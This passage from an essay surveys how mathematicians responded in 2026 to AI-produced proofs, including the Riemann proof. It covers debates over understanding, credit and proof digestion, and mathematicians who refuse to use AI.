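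Other groups are trying to agree on broader principles. The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a September 2025 conference, sets out values that its 4,443 signatories want mathematicians to protect (Leiden Declaration, *Signatories*). Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the declaration, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to draw up recommendations, and one of their five working groups dealt with how to evaluate and publish research (Planet Musings, 2026).

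Tao has proposed giving less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying a proof until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Dana Moshkovitz has already spent weeks on this kind of work. Since about 2009, she had studied the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), writes in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that she spent nearly all her time trying to understand the proof with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and other colleagues. They used GPT-6 Astra to help. By the end of the month, she had given two whiteboard talks and probably understood the proof as well as anyone.

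One survey respondent thought a career reduced to digestion would be unpleasant, while another was fairly relaxed about it because discovering things first had never been the main point. Prestige is also an obstacle, because Tao's proposal would require departments to reward exposition. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that mathematicians praise explanation in private but give the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy's view that exposition is work for second-rate minds.

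### Reactions to the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof made this disagreement public. On the day it was announced, the Association for Human Mathematics rejected it as a model for research. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, and that no human understood it or could take responsibility for it.

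The first objection lasted a day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Several people had run the code independently, using different checking programs. The second objection still stood, because mathematicians didn't yet know why the theorem was true, according to Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean.

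Some of the difficulty was deliberate. Alpöge first said he was releasing only Lean code because a written paper would run to more than 250,000 pages. A few days later he admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. He said that since he couldn't produce anything readable, he had made it as long as possible, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. The shortened version posted that week is less than a two-hundredth as long. The first proof's length is therefore a poor guide to how hard the argument will be to understand once people have tidied it.

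In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further than the association and argue that a proof must be understandable to people and give them insight. By their definition, Alpöge hasn't released a proof. They acknowledge that the proofs people write are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so they value communication above formal perfection.

Their definition describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but it omits a proof's role in establishing other results. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof establishes all of those conclusions, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis holds.

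Yates, a mathematician and broadcaster, suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' Move 37. Naskręcki had made the same comparison about his own case in March. The comparison suits the Riemann proof better because the result is famous and the code is public, though mathematicians have barely begun to learn from the proof.

An earlier case shows why people fear that such results will do harm. In a 1994 essay, the Fields Medallist William Thurston recalled that early in his career he quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He explained his ideas poorly, and other mathematicians left the subject. Timothy Gowers has warned that AI could have the same effect on mathematics as a whole, leaving a vast literature that no community of experts understands.

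### Mathematicians who refuse to use AI

Vladimir Lazić, a mathematician at Saarland University, turned against AI in 2026, unlike most mathematicians who changed their views. In *Where I stand on AI*, Lazić (2026) recalls mostly ignoring AI before May because it had dealt only with problems he considered unimportant. Then colleagues he admired began to post papers labelled "AI generated, human verified", and prominent mathematicians encouraged others to use the tools. Tsimerman's move to OpenAI finally led him to refuse to use AI in mathematics or anywhere else.

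His best argument is that a mathematician who signs a machine's proof does the same thing as a professor who gives a student a problem, polishes the student's complete solution and publishes it alone, with a note that the work was "student generated, professor verified". Everyone would call the professor's behaviour misconduct. The comparison is imperfect because the student loses credit and perhaps a career, and a model has no career to lose. But the professor and the mathematician both mislead readers about their own abilities, which the STOC organisers are also trying to prevent.

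Lazić's predictions are less convincing. He expects the profession to split into those who refuse AI and those who embrace it, with the second group losing their reputations, their students and finally their interest in mathematics. He also expects nobody to care about AI-generated results, but Moshkovitz, Khot and their colleagues have already spent weeks studying one.

Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist who heads the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, is less outspoken. The Next Web reports that when he signed the Leiden Declaration, he said he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text. Neither his position nor Lazić's depends on AI being bad at mathematics, so better models give them no reason to change their practice. Collas (2026) takes a similar position in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He accepts that machines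 produce a real part of mathematics, but he sees human understanding as the purpose of the work and theorems as its residue.

The results of 2026 have therefore affected some objections much more than others.

| Objection | Raised by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has solved no major open problem | seewoo5, March | Overtaken in May |
| Models are nowhere near experienced mathematicians | Schneier, August | Overtaken for problem solving |
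| Nobody can be certain the Riemann proof is correct | Association for Human Mathematics, November | Overtaken the next day |
| Models hide mistakes in confident prose | Litt and Abouzaid, after First Proof's first round | Solved for proofs in Lean, but not for ordinary text |
| Models do poorly on open-ended questions | Pixton, August | No clear test yet |
| Models omit credit to earlier work | Williams, June | No sign of a solution |
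| Nobody understands the Riemann proof | Association for Human Mathematics and Buzzard, November | Still largely true |

### Scores or first-hand experience

Naskręcki knew the first Tier 4 scores in the summer of 2025 and expected them to rise, but he announced his singularity only when a model solved his own problem. Ono and Aaronson also changed their views after watching a model do the kind of work they do. First-hand experience had the clearest effect on seewoo5, a student who rejected a published score but accepted much higher ones without surprise after seeing similar models at work in Berkeley.

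First-hand experience can also keep a person sceptical. Pixton accepts that models have solved famous problems, but he judges their usefulness by his own problems, which they seldom solve. One of the survey's respondents asked a model to prove a small lemma, got a faulty proof and references the model couldn't produce, and called the exercise a complete waste of time and money. Each judgement can reasonably guide what that person does next week, but one researcher's problems are too small and unusual a sample to show reliably what models can do in general.

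Other mathematicians have changed their views without seeing AI solve one of their own problems. First Proof's results exceeded Litt's expectations, though the problems weren't his. Tsimerman cites the trend of AI passing one barrier after another that people had thought would hold. Lazić changed his view because of how his colleagues behaved. People like Litt are probably underrepresented in the published stories, because someone who gradually raises an estimate while reading test results has no particular day to write about.

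The young mathematicians in the survey may be the largest group to have changed their views mostly without this experience. Few of them can have seen a model solve a problem they had spent years on, and some had hardly used AI at all. Yet seven in ten thought that, over a couple of months, they had become less likely to stay in the profession, even though the most prominent results in that period concerned other people's problems. They had to decide whether to build a career on work that AI might soon do, and they couldn't put off that decision until AI solved a problem of their own.
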